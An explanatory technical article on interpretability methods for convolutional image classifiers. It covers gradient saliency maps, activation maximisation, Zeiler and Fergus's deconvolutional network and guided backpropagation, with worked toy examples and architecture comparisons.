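# Gradient saliency and activation maximisation in convolutional networks, and how they depend on architecture

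## What do these methods show, and which parts of a network do they pass through?

Gradient saliency and activation maximisation are two families of methods for inspecting neural networks that classify images. A saliency map marks the pixels of a given photograph to which a chosen number inside the network is sensitive. Activation maximisation starts from noise or a blank image and builds a new image that makes such a number as large as possible. Researchers developed both mostly on convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition from 2012 until about 2020. Both use derivatives that run through every layer between the chosen number and the pixels, so their results depend on what those layers do.

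### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a convenient example, an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers across three colour channels.

The first layer is a convolution with 96 filters, each a block of 7 by 7 by 3 learned weights. To apply a filter, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products to get one number. It then moves the filter by two pixels, a step length called the stride, and repeats the calculation. The grid of numbers from one filter is a feature map, or channel, and each number in it is a unit (many papers write "neuron"). Because the weights stay the same as the filter moves, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same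 edge anywhere else.

Every number then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Without a non-linear step between them, two convolutions in a row amount to one larger convolution, and the extra depth adds nothing.

Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 region of a feature map. Neighbouring regions are two positions apart here, so pooling roughly halves the map's height and width. The first layer then rescales values across channels and outputs 96 maps of 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers apply similar operations, and the last outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6. Each unit in these final maps depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field.

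At this point the network arranges the 6 × 6 × 256 = 9216 numbers in one long list and feeds it to fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every number on the list. These layers therefore apply different weights to a dog's ear at the top left than to the same ear at the bottom right. Many later networks instead use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions, so that a feature counts equally wherever it occurs.

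Either way, the last layer gives one number per class, the class score or logit $S_c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore visualises class scores. It also reports that images synthesised to maximise the probability were "not visually prominent".

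### A gradient taken in the pixels

Training and visualisation both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output layer backwards. In training, the image and its correct label stay fixed, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. Backpropagation gives the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight, and the weights are then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An input gradient is computed the same way, but with the weights fixed, and it is the derivative of a chosen score, rather than the loss, with respect to the pixels.

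Simonyan and colleagues motivate the idea with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written as a list of pixel values. There the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

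The list $w$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, so we can display it as a picture. A large entry means that a small change to that colour value changes the score a lot.

A toy network shows what the chain rule does on the way down. Take a strip of four grey pixels with the values 5, 2, 1 and 4, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The filter gives 3, 1 and −3, and the ReLU changes these to 3, 1 and 0. Max-pooling over all three keeps the 3, and a final weight of 2 makes the score 6. Now swap the max-pooling for average pooling and leave everything else alone. The score becomes 2 × (3 + 1 + 0)/3, about 2.67, and the gradient changes as well:

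| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient with max-pooling | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with average pooling | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

Max-pooling passes the derivative only to the pair of pixels with the largest difference. With average pooling, the derivative reaches both pairs with a positive difference, but it is zero for pixel 2 because raising that pixel lowers one difference and raises the next by the same amount. Someone who saw only the two maps would therefore identify different pixels as important, even though the image and filter are the same.

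Pixel 4 has a zero in both rows because the ReLU sets its pair's output to zero, but this holds only for small changes. Darkening pixel 4 from 4 to 0 makes the pair's output positive, which raises the score under average pooling. An input gradient describes the effect of small changes to one image, so it can miss pixels that would matter after a larger change.

### One photograph, or any input at all

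A saliency map shows which pixels in a particular photograph matter to a given score, while activation maximisation looks for the kind of input that excites a given unit in general. Researchers often call such an input a "preferred stimulus", meaning only that the unit responds strongly to it. The term comes from neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel found in the 1950s that a particular cell in a cat's visual cortex fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles.

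Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the search as $x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$. The usual way to look for $x^*$ is gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The derivative on the right is the input gradient again. A saliency map is this gradient evaluated once, at a real photograph. Activation maximisation evaluates it repeatedly and changes the image a little each time, with a step size $\epsilon$ that the researcher chooses by trial and error.

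Suppose pixel values in the toy network range from 0 to 9. With max-pooling, the highest possible score is 18, and any strip that contains a 9 followed directly by a 0 reaches it, whatever the other two pixels are. With average pooling, the strip 9, 0, 0, 0 scores only 6, while 9, 0, 9, 0 scores 12, the maximum. Activation maximisation therefore produces an image with a repeated edge for the average-pooled network, while the max-pooled network gives one edge and two edges the same score. The architecture also affects the synthesised image, in this case by changing which inputs score highest.

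Saliency maps and synthesised images can complement each other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. A saliency map could in principle show which, but not whether the unit also responds to aeroplanes. A synthesised image might show that, though it would not explain the unit's response to any particular photograph.

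### The networks that recur

Researchers have tried these methods on fairly few architectures, most of them designed for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1000 classes.

AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus's network is a modified version of AlexNet, and CaffeNet is a near-copy. BVLC, the Berkeley group that released CaffeNet, lists two differences from AlexNet: CaffeNet pools before it normalises, and it was trained without one kind of artificial variation in lighting.

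*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain stack of 11 to 19 layers with 3 by 3 filters throughout. Three such filters in a row cover the same patch as one 7 by 7 filter and use fewer weights, but they put three ReLUs in the path instead of one. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, most of them in "Inception modules". Each module runs filters of several sizes and a max-pooling branch side by side, then stacks the outputs. In the paper's tests, replacing fully connected layers with average pooling raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

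ResNet adds skip connections, so that each block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $F(x) + x$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* after finding that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), even on the training data. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, and they went on to train networks of 152 layers.

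*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which replaces the stack of convolutions with layers of self-attention. ViT cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each self-attention layer then updates every token with a weighted sum over all the tokens, using weights computed afresh for each image. An extra "class token", which corresponds to no patch, collects the information used for classification. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer, but without attention.

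| Network | Non-linearity | How the maps shrink | Last steps before the scores | Skip connections | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CaffeNet | ReLU | Stride 4 in the first layer, then max-pooling | Fully connected layers | No | No |
| VGG | ReLU | Five max-pooling layers; every filter has stride 1 | Three fully connected layers | No | No |
| GoogLeNet | ReLU | Stride 2 in the first layer, then max-pooling | Global average pooling, one linear layer | No | No |
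| ResNet | ReLU | Stride 2 in the first layer, one max-pooling layer, then convolutions with stride 2 | Global average pooling, one linear layer | Yes | No |
| ConvNeXt | GELU | Stride 4 in the first layer, then convolutions with stride 2 | Global average pooling, one linear layer | Yes | No |
| ViT | GELU | One cut into patches; no shrinking after that | Class token, then a linear layer (after fine-tuning) | Yes | Yes |

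GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. It outputs a small negative value for most inputs below zero, so it has no sharp border between "on" and "off".

### How the two lines met

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced activation maximisation, the older of the two families of methods, in 2009, on networks that learn without labels. Zeiler and Fergus objected in 2013 that the search for the best image needs a careful starting point, and that a single image does not show a unit's invariances, meaning the changes in the input that leave its response intact. They instead used a deconvolutional network, which projects a unit's activation on a real photograph back to the pixels through reversed layers. For each feature map, they showed projections from the nine photographs with the strongest responses, so that a reader could see the variety.

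According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016), Simonyan and colleagues followed a month later. They applied the Montreal search to an ImageNet classifier and proposed the gradient saliency map, crediting David Baehrens and colleagues with a similar use of derivatives in 2010. They also compared the deconvolutional network with the ordinary gradient for each type of layer, and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. They did not resolve the complaint about invariances, since their synthesised images mix several aspects of a class in one picture.

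That comparison by layer type suggests a claim to test on all of these methods, which is that the picture each one produces should depend on which layers the network has, because the method works layer by layer to get from a unit to the pixels or to search for an image. Grün and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that treat the network as a black box and methods that use its structure. Covering parts of a photograph with a grey square and watching the class score requires no knowledge of the layers, whereas a backward pass needs a rule for each layer.

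Some of these methods depend on architecture more than others. Almost every layer in use has an ordinary gradient, so a saliency map can still be computed for a new architecture, though it will look different. GoogLeNet, for example, averages over its last feature maps, which are 7 by 7, so the derivative of a class score with respect to a given channel is the same at all 49 positions. Any information about location in its saliency map has to come from the layers below. VGG's fully connected layers, in contrast, can send a different value back to each position. The deconvolutional network depends more on architecture than gradient saliency does, because Zeiler and Fergus wrote rules only for filters, ReLUs and max-pooling, and these don't cover networks with other parts.

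Such a change can leave accuracy almost the same. When Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU while developing ConvNeXt, accuracy stayed at 80.6%. When they replaced ResNet's opening convolution and max-pooling with a single convolution of stride 4, it rose from 79.4% to 79.5%. These parts are nearly interchangeable to a designer, but the early backward methods have special rules for them.

Sharper pictures are also hard to attribute to any one cause. Grün and colleagues ran guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals at each ReLU, on two photographs with AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. The networks' error rates ranged from 41.8% to 23.4%, and those with lower error produced more sharply focused maps. They take this as a sign that such maps help explain why some networks perform better. They may be right, but the networks also differ in stride,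 pooling, depth and skip connections, and comparing them on two photographs cannot separate the effects of those differences from that of accuracy.

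## How is a gradient saliency map computed, and how does it differ from the deconvolutional network?

A saliency map and a deconvolutional projection are calculated in almost the same way, by working backwards from one number inside the network to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvolutional network to reconstruct the pattern that had caused an activation, while Simonyan and colleagues used the saliency map to show the derivative of a class score.

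### Running the layers in reverse

Zeiler and others proposed deconvolutional networks, or deconvnets, in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels. In Zeiler and Fergus's later work, the deconvnet applies the weights of a trained classifier in the opposite direction and is not trained itself.

The deconvnet procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on a photograph and records which position held the largest value in each max-pooling region. Each record is called a "switch". The researcher then picks one activation, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and passes the result back towards the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet unpools, rectifies and filters, in that order.

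Max-pooling discards all but one value in each region, so unpooling can only be approximate. The deconvnet puts the signal back at the position stored in the switch and fills the rest of the region with zeros. It then applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus include this step because feature maps after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. Finally, the deconvnet applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

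The flip follows from how a filter slides. As the filter moves right, a given pixel lies under weights progressively closer to the filter's left edge, so the pixel connects to successive outputs through the weights in reverse order. Sending a signal from those outputs back to the pixel therefore uses a flipped filter.

In the toy network from the previous section, the strip 5, 2, 1, 4 gave differences of 3, 1 and −3, and max-pooling kept the 3. The deconvnet starts from that 3. Unpooling gives 3, 0, 0, and the ReLU leaves this unchanged. The flipped filter then adds 3 to pixel 1 and subtracts 3 from pixel 2, so the projection is 3, −3, 0, 0. This shows the pattern that the unit responded to, a bright pixel followed by a darker one, but doesn't recover the original pixel values of 5 and 2.

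When Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to their ImageNet classifier, the projections grew more complex with depth. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. One layer 5 feature map responded strongly to nine photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background of each.

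They also checked some projections by covering parts of the photograph with a grey square. Activity in the feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure visible in the projection. This is good evidence that the projection showed the right region, though they reported it for only three photographs. It is weaker evidence about the details, because the square is much coarser than the lines and textures in the projection.

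In the same test, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest layer 5 feature map for a photograph of a car responded to the writing on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A classifier combines many feature maps, so a projection of the strongest one can be accurate without explaining the classification.

### Using the pictures to change the network

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to look for faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the projections from layer 2 showed aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so it measures each filter's response only at every fourth pixel. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every five pixels look like stripes that repeat every twenty. With a stride of 2, the samples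 are close enough to capture the real stripes.

They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new layer 2 projections were cleaner and had no aliasing. On the ImageNet validation photographs, their copy of AlexNet ranked a wrong class first 40.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the modified network. The right class was missing from the top five guesses 18.1% of the time for the copy and 16.5% for the modified network.

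The smaller filters and stride in the first layer may not account for the whole improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus also changed other layers. AlexNet had sparse connections in layers 3 to 5 because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split it across two graphics processors, and Zeiler and Fergus made these connections dense. They also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. They did not report a run that changed only the first layer, so their error figures do not isolate the effect of aliasing.

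The diagnosis needed the deconvnet only for the evidence from layer 2. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so displaying them as small colour images doesn't require a backward pass. A stride of 4 isn't always harmful, since ConvNeXt starts with one and lost no accuracy from it.

### From a class score to a map

Simonyan and colleagues started from the class score instead of a feature map. Their linear approximation to the network, given in the previous section, is a first-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the function's slope at one point and ignores its curvature. The slope $w$ is the list of derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. To compute it, the researcher runs the image forward, sets the gradient to 1 at $S_c$ and 0 at every other class score, and backpropagates to the pixels. This gives three derivatives for each pixel, one per colour channel.

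A map needs one value per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value across the colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{h(i,j,k)} \right|$$

Here $h(i,j,k)$ is the index in $w$ of the derivative for colour channel $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.5. Brighter pixels in the map have higher saliency, but the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value raises or lowers the score, because the absolute value removes the sign.

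Computing a saliency map takes one backward pass, whereas covering parts of the image with a grey square takes a new forward pass for each position of the square. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the saliency maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, just as AlexNet's standard test procedure averages predictions. Their maps are therefore probably smoother than the gradient from a single pass.

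*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input, and keeps the signs. In one experiment, a classifier told handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The explanation vector for a two marked the missing strokes that would turn it into an eight, and sometimes also existing ink that would have to be removed. Simonyan and colleagues, who credited the group's 2010 journal article, take the absolute value of the gradient, which would mark both sets of pixels in the same way.

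Baehrens and colleagues also compared derivatives with established chemical knowledge. They trained a classifier to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations, then ranked the substructures by their average derivative over 4512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to be harmful ranked near the top, and the five known to be protective had an average rank of 138. Each derivative measures the effect of slightly more of a substructure, which is easier to interpret than the effect of a brighter pixel, because a pixel's brightness means little without the pixels around it.

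### How well the maps locate objects

Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest, which required entrants to name the object and draw a box around it. They had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes.

A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so thresholding the map would give a box that is too small. Simonyan and colleagues used colour to find the rest of the object. They took the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. They then used GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, to divide the image into object and background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated the procedure for each of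 the network's five most likely classes.

The error was 46.4%. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013), reached 29.9% with a network trained on labelled boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had an error of 50.0% on the same data despite using boxes in training, but it relied on older techniques rather than a convolutional network.

This is a respectable result for a method that was not trained to localise objects, but it depends on more than the saliency map. A box counts as correct only if the class is right and the box's overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is above 0.5. The network left the correct class out of its top five for 17.7% of the validation photographs, so wrong labels probably account for more than a third of the 46.4% error. GraphCut may also have lowered the error by repairing poor maps. Simonyan and colleagues didn't report the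 error for a simple alternative, such as always drawing a box in the middle of the image, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed.

Supervised methods soon moved further ahead. In 2014, Simonyan and Zisserman won the localisation task with an error of 25.3%, using a VGG network trained to predict the box's coordinates directly.

### Comparing the two methods layer by layer

Simonyan and colleagues also worked out how the gradient relates to the deconvnet. Let $X_n$ be the input to layer $n$, $X_{n+1}$ its output, $f$ the activation under study, and $R_n$ the deconvnet's reconstruction of $X_n$.

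For a convolution with filter $K_n$, the chain rule multiplies the signal from above by the flipped filter $\widehat{K_n}$, as the deconvnet does:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K_n}, \qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \widehat{K_n}$$

The two methods also agree at max-pooling. Backpropagation passes the gradient only to the position of the maximum, which is the position stored in the deconvnet's switch. In the toy network, the gradient of the pooled unit is 1, −1, 0, 0, and the deconvnet's projection was 3, −3, 0, 0. They differ only by a factor of 3, because the deconvnet starts from the activation's value, 3, and backpropagation starts from 1.

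They part at the ReLU:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0), \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, whatever the gradient's sign. The deconvnet passes back any positive signal, whether or not the ReLU was active for this photograph.

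A small example shows the consequences. Let an image have two pixels, $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, and let three hidden units compute $a - b$, $b - a$ and $b$, each followed by a ReLU. The score adds their outputs with weights 2, 1 and −1, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 2 = 4. Starting both methods from 1, these signals come out below each ReLU:

| Hidden unit | Input to its ReLU | Weight in the score | Gradient | Deconvnet |
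|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - b$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $b - a$ | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

At the pixels, the gradient is 2 for $a$ and −3 for $b$, while the deconvnet gives 1 and −1. The gradient gives the correct effect of small changes. For example, raising $b$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 4 to 3.7. The deconvnet includes a unit that was off for this image and leaves out one that was on and lowered the score, so its values do not predict how the score will change.

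Descriptions of the deconvnet differ on this rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write that the deconvnet lets a signal through only if the ReLU was on in the forward pass, which is the gradient's rule. Zeiler and Fergus's own account supports Simonyan and colleagues' formula. In a footnote to the published version, they add that they had tried the forward rule, which gives something very close to the ordinary gradient, and found the pictures "significantly less clear". They preferred the deconvnet because of how its pictures looked. Clearer pictures are easier to study, but they don't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

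Simonyan and colleagues' comparison leaves out another difference. Zeiler and Fergus's network rescales values across channels after some layers. The deconvnet skips this step when projecting back towards the input, whereas a gradient includes the derivative of the rescaling. The two methods are therefore equivalent for convolution and max-pooling, but not for every other part of the network.

The gradient can start from a unit in any layer, including the fully connected layers and the class scores, so Simonyan and colleagues called it a generalisation of the deconvnet. Strictly speaking, the deconvnet isn't a special case of the gradient, because it uses a different rule at ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, which appeared in 2014, applies both ReLU rules at once.

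### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with a linear model, in which they took the size of a weight as the importance of its pixel. Even in a linear model, importance can mean either how much the output changes when an input changes or how much that input contributes to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that will be worth $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if somebody puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

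The derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly from its current value. The $105,000 is a contribution, the part of the total that is due to an input compared with having none of it. In a linear model with a starting point of zero, the contribution is the derivative multiplied by the input. Ancona and colleagues class saliency maps as measures of sensitivity, and argue that people who want an explanation usually want contributions.

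Multiplying by the input isn't enough for a saturated unit, one whose output has stopped rising. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal case:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero, so a saliency map would show this input as black. This correctly indicates that small changes to $x$ have no effect, but it doesn't mean that $x$ is unused, since the output would be 0 without it.

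The same problem affects the grey-square test when there are two inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a unit that reaches its full output of 1 when two inputs add up to 1 or more. Suppose the inputs stand for a dog's two eyes and both equal 1. The gradient is zero for each eye. Covering one eye doesn't change the output either, because the other eye is enough to keep it at 1, and the output falls to 0 only when both are covered.

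The deconvnet gives zero here too. The inputs reduce the activity of a hidden ReLU, and that ReLU's activity reduces the output. The signal reaching the ReLU from above is therefore negative, so the deconvnet removes it. The same ReLU blocks the gradient because its forward input was negative.

One remedy is to look at more than one point. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients choose a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

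$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. The method gives each of the two eyes 0.5. Its contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also compares the input with a reference and gives each eye 0.5, using a single backward pass.

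These methods require choosing a baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects that the result depends on that choice, and instead assigns part of the output to the network's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. In the saturated example, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant at the front of the formula. The contributions again add up to the output, without a baseline, but $x$ still gets zero, as it does with the plain gradient.

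Even with the same baseline, two methods can divide credit among the inputs differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which inputs could be added, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

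The example of the two eyes shows why one number per input cannot be right for every purpose. Covering one eye changes the output by 0 and covering both changes it by 1, so no fixed pair of contributions predicts both changes. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two other methods: their values predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Unlike a gradient, which is well defined, a contribution therefore depends on which comparison the researcher specifies.

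Saturation is another reason to visualise class scores rather than probabilities. The derivative of a class probability $P_c$ with respect to its own score is $P_c(1 - P_c)$. If the network assigns "dog" a probability of 99.9%, this derivative is about 0.001, so even a pixel that strongly affects the score barely changes the probability. Baehrens and colleagues, who used probabilities, warned that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat.

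Researchers still run into both issues. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, defines saliency by the effect of a small change in a pixel, but then describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". That description could lead readers to mistake sensitivity for contribution. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes the two by multiplying the sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value before calling the result a contribution map.

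Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction on a small ReLU network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They derived reference values for sensitivity and contribution from the equations. The two kinds of method measured different quantities, and neither was a poor version of the other. The network's sensitivities could also be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best. The network had three inputs and no convolutions, so we can infer little about image classifiers from the size of these errors. But the result shows that an accurate network can have the wrong gradients, which a correctly computed saliency map will display.

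*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that smooth activation functions such as GELU also have nearly flat regions. The gradient there is usually not exactly zero, but it can be so small that the map looks much the same as with ReLU.

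## Why did the deconvolutional network fail without max-pooling, and what replaced it?

The deconvnet gets its switches from max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) at the University of Freiburg trained a classifier without max-pooling to find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. The deconvnet produced poor visualisations of this network, so they changed its rule for ReLUs and called the result guided backpropagation.

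### Replacing pooling with convolution

Pooling combines the values $f_i$ in a small region of one feature map. A general form is

$$s = \Big(\sum_i |f_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

which approaches the largest value as $p$ grows, so max-pooling is the limiting case. A convolution with the same region and stride reads the same values, but it uses learned weights and also mixes in the other channels. Springenberg and colleagues list three reasons why pooling might help. It could make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input, it shrinks the maps so that later units cover more of the image, and it keeps the channels separate, which might make training easier. They guessed that only the shrinking matters, and a convolution with a stride of 2 also shrinks the maps.

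They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, with three base networks called A, B and C. In the "All-CNN" version of each, a convolution with stride 2 replaces each max-pooling layer. This adds weights, so they also trained a matched version with both the extra convolutions and the pooling. Another version had neither, and instead used a larger stride in the convolution before each removed pooling layer.

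| Version | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network with max-pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| No pooling, larger stride | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Extra convolutions and max-pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |
| All-CNN: convolutions instead of pooling | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |

The All-CNN networks beat their base networks, but so did the matched networks that kept pooling, so most of the gain probably came from the extra convolutions. The last two rows differ by at most 0.23 percentage points, and for network A the version with pooling did better. Gaps this small mean little, because Springenberg and colleagues set the training schedule using base network A and tuned only the learning rate for each of the others. Still, replacing max-pooling caused no clear loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

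The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. A 12-layer all-convolutional network with about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet had an error of 41.2%, against the 40.7% that Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported for AlexNet. Springenberg and colleagues did not train a matched ImageNet network with pooling, and described the experiment as a proof of concept. Later designs also moved away from max-pooling. ResNet has a single max-pooling layer and ConvNeXt has none, so a method that needs switches can get them from only one layer in ResNet and from none in ConvNeXt.

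### Why the missing switches mattered

The deconvnet can run on an all-convolutional network. It reverses a stride-2 convolution by sending each signal back through the filter's weights to every position the filter covered, which requires no switch.

The switches also tied the projection to a particular photograph. The deconvnet uses the same filters for every photograph, and its ReLU rule does not depend on the forward pass, so the photograph affects the projection only through the switches and the size of the starting activation. Without the switches, the deconvnet gives the same picture of a unit for every photograph.

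The toy network from the earlier sections shows the effect. Its filter takes the differences between neighbouring pixels in a strip of four. Suppose that a convolution now adds up the three differences after the ReLU, instead of max-pooling them. Starting from 1, the deconvnet sends a signal of 1 to each difference. Each middle pixel then receives +1 from one difference and −1 from the next, which cancel:

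| Strip | Differences | Deconvnet | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1, 4 | 3, 1, −3 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 4, 1, 2, 5 | 3, −1, −3 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |

The gradient differs between the two strips because different ReLUs are active, but the deconvnet's projection is the same for both and doesn't show where the brightness falls in either.

Springenberg and colleagues obtained one clear pattern per unit in the first three layers of the ImageNet network without using any photograph. Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors that usually appear in the first layer, appeared only in the third. In higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They attribute this to invariance, meaning that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns. No single picture can represent them all, so a useful reconstruction has to start from a particular image.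 Grün and colleagues write that the deconvnet would not work on this network because the network lacks max-pooling, but that claim is too strong for the lower layers.

### Adding the forward mask

An ordinary gradient already depends on the photograph, since it passes only through ReLUs that were active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation applies this condition together with the deconvnet's. In the notation of the previous section, where $X_n$ is the input to a ReLU and $R_{n+1}$ is the signal arriving from above, the rule is

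$$R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

A signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. Springenberg and colleagues drop negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation they want to visualise. They call the method guided backpropagation because this second condition adds "guidance" from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. The first condition makes the result depend on the photograph again, so in their view the pattern of active ReLUs substitutes for the switches.

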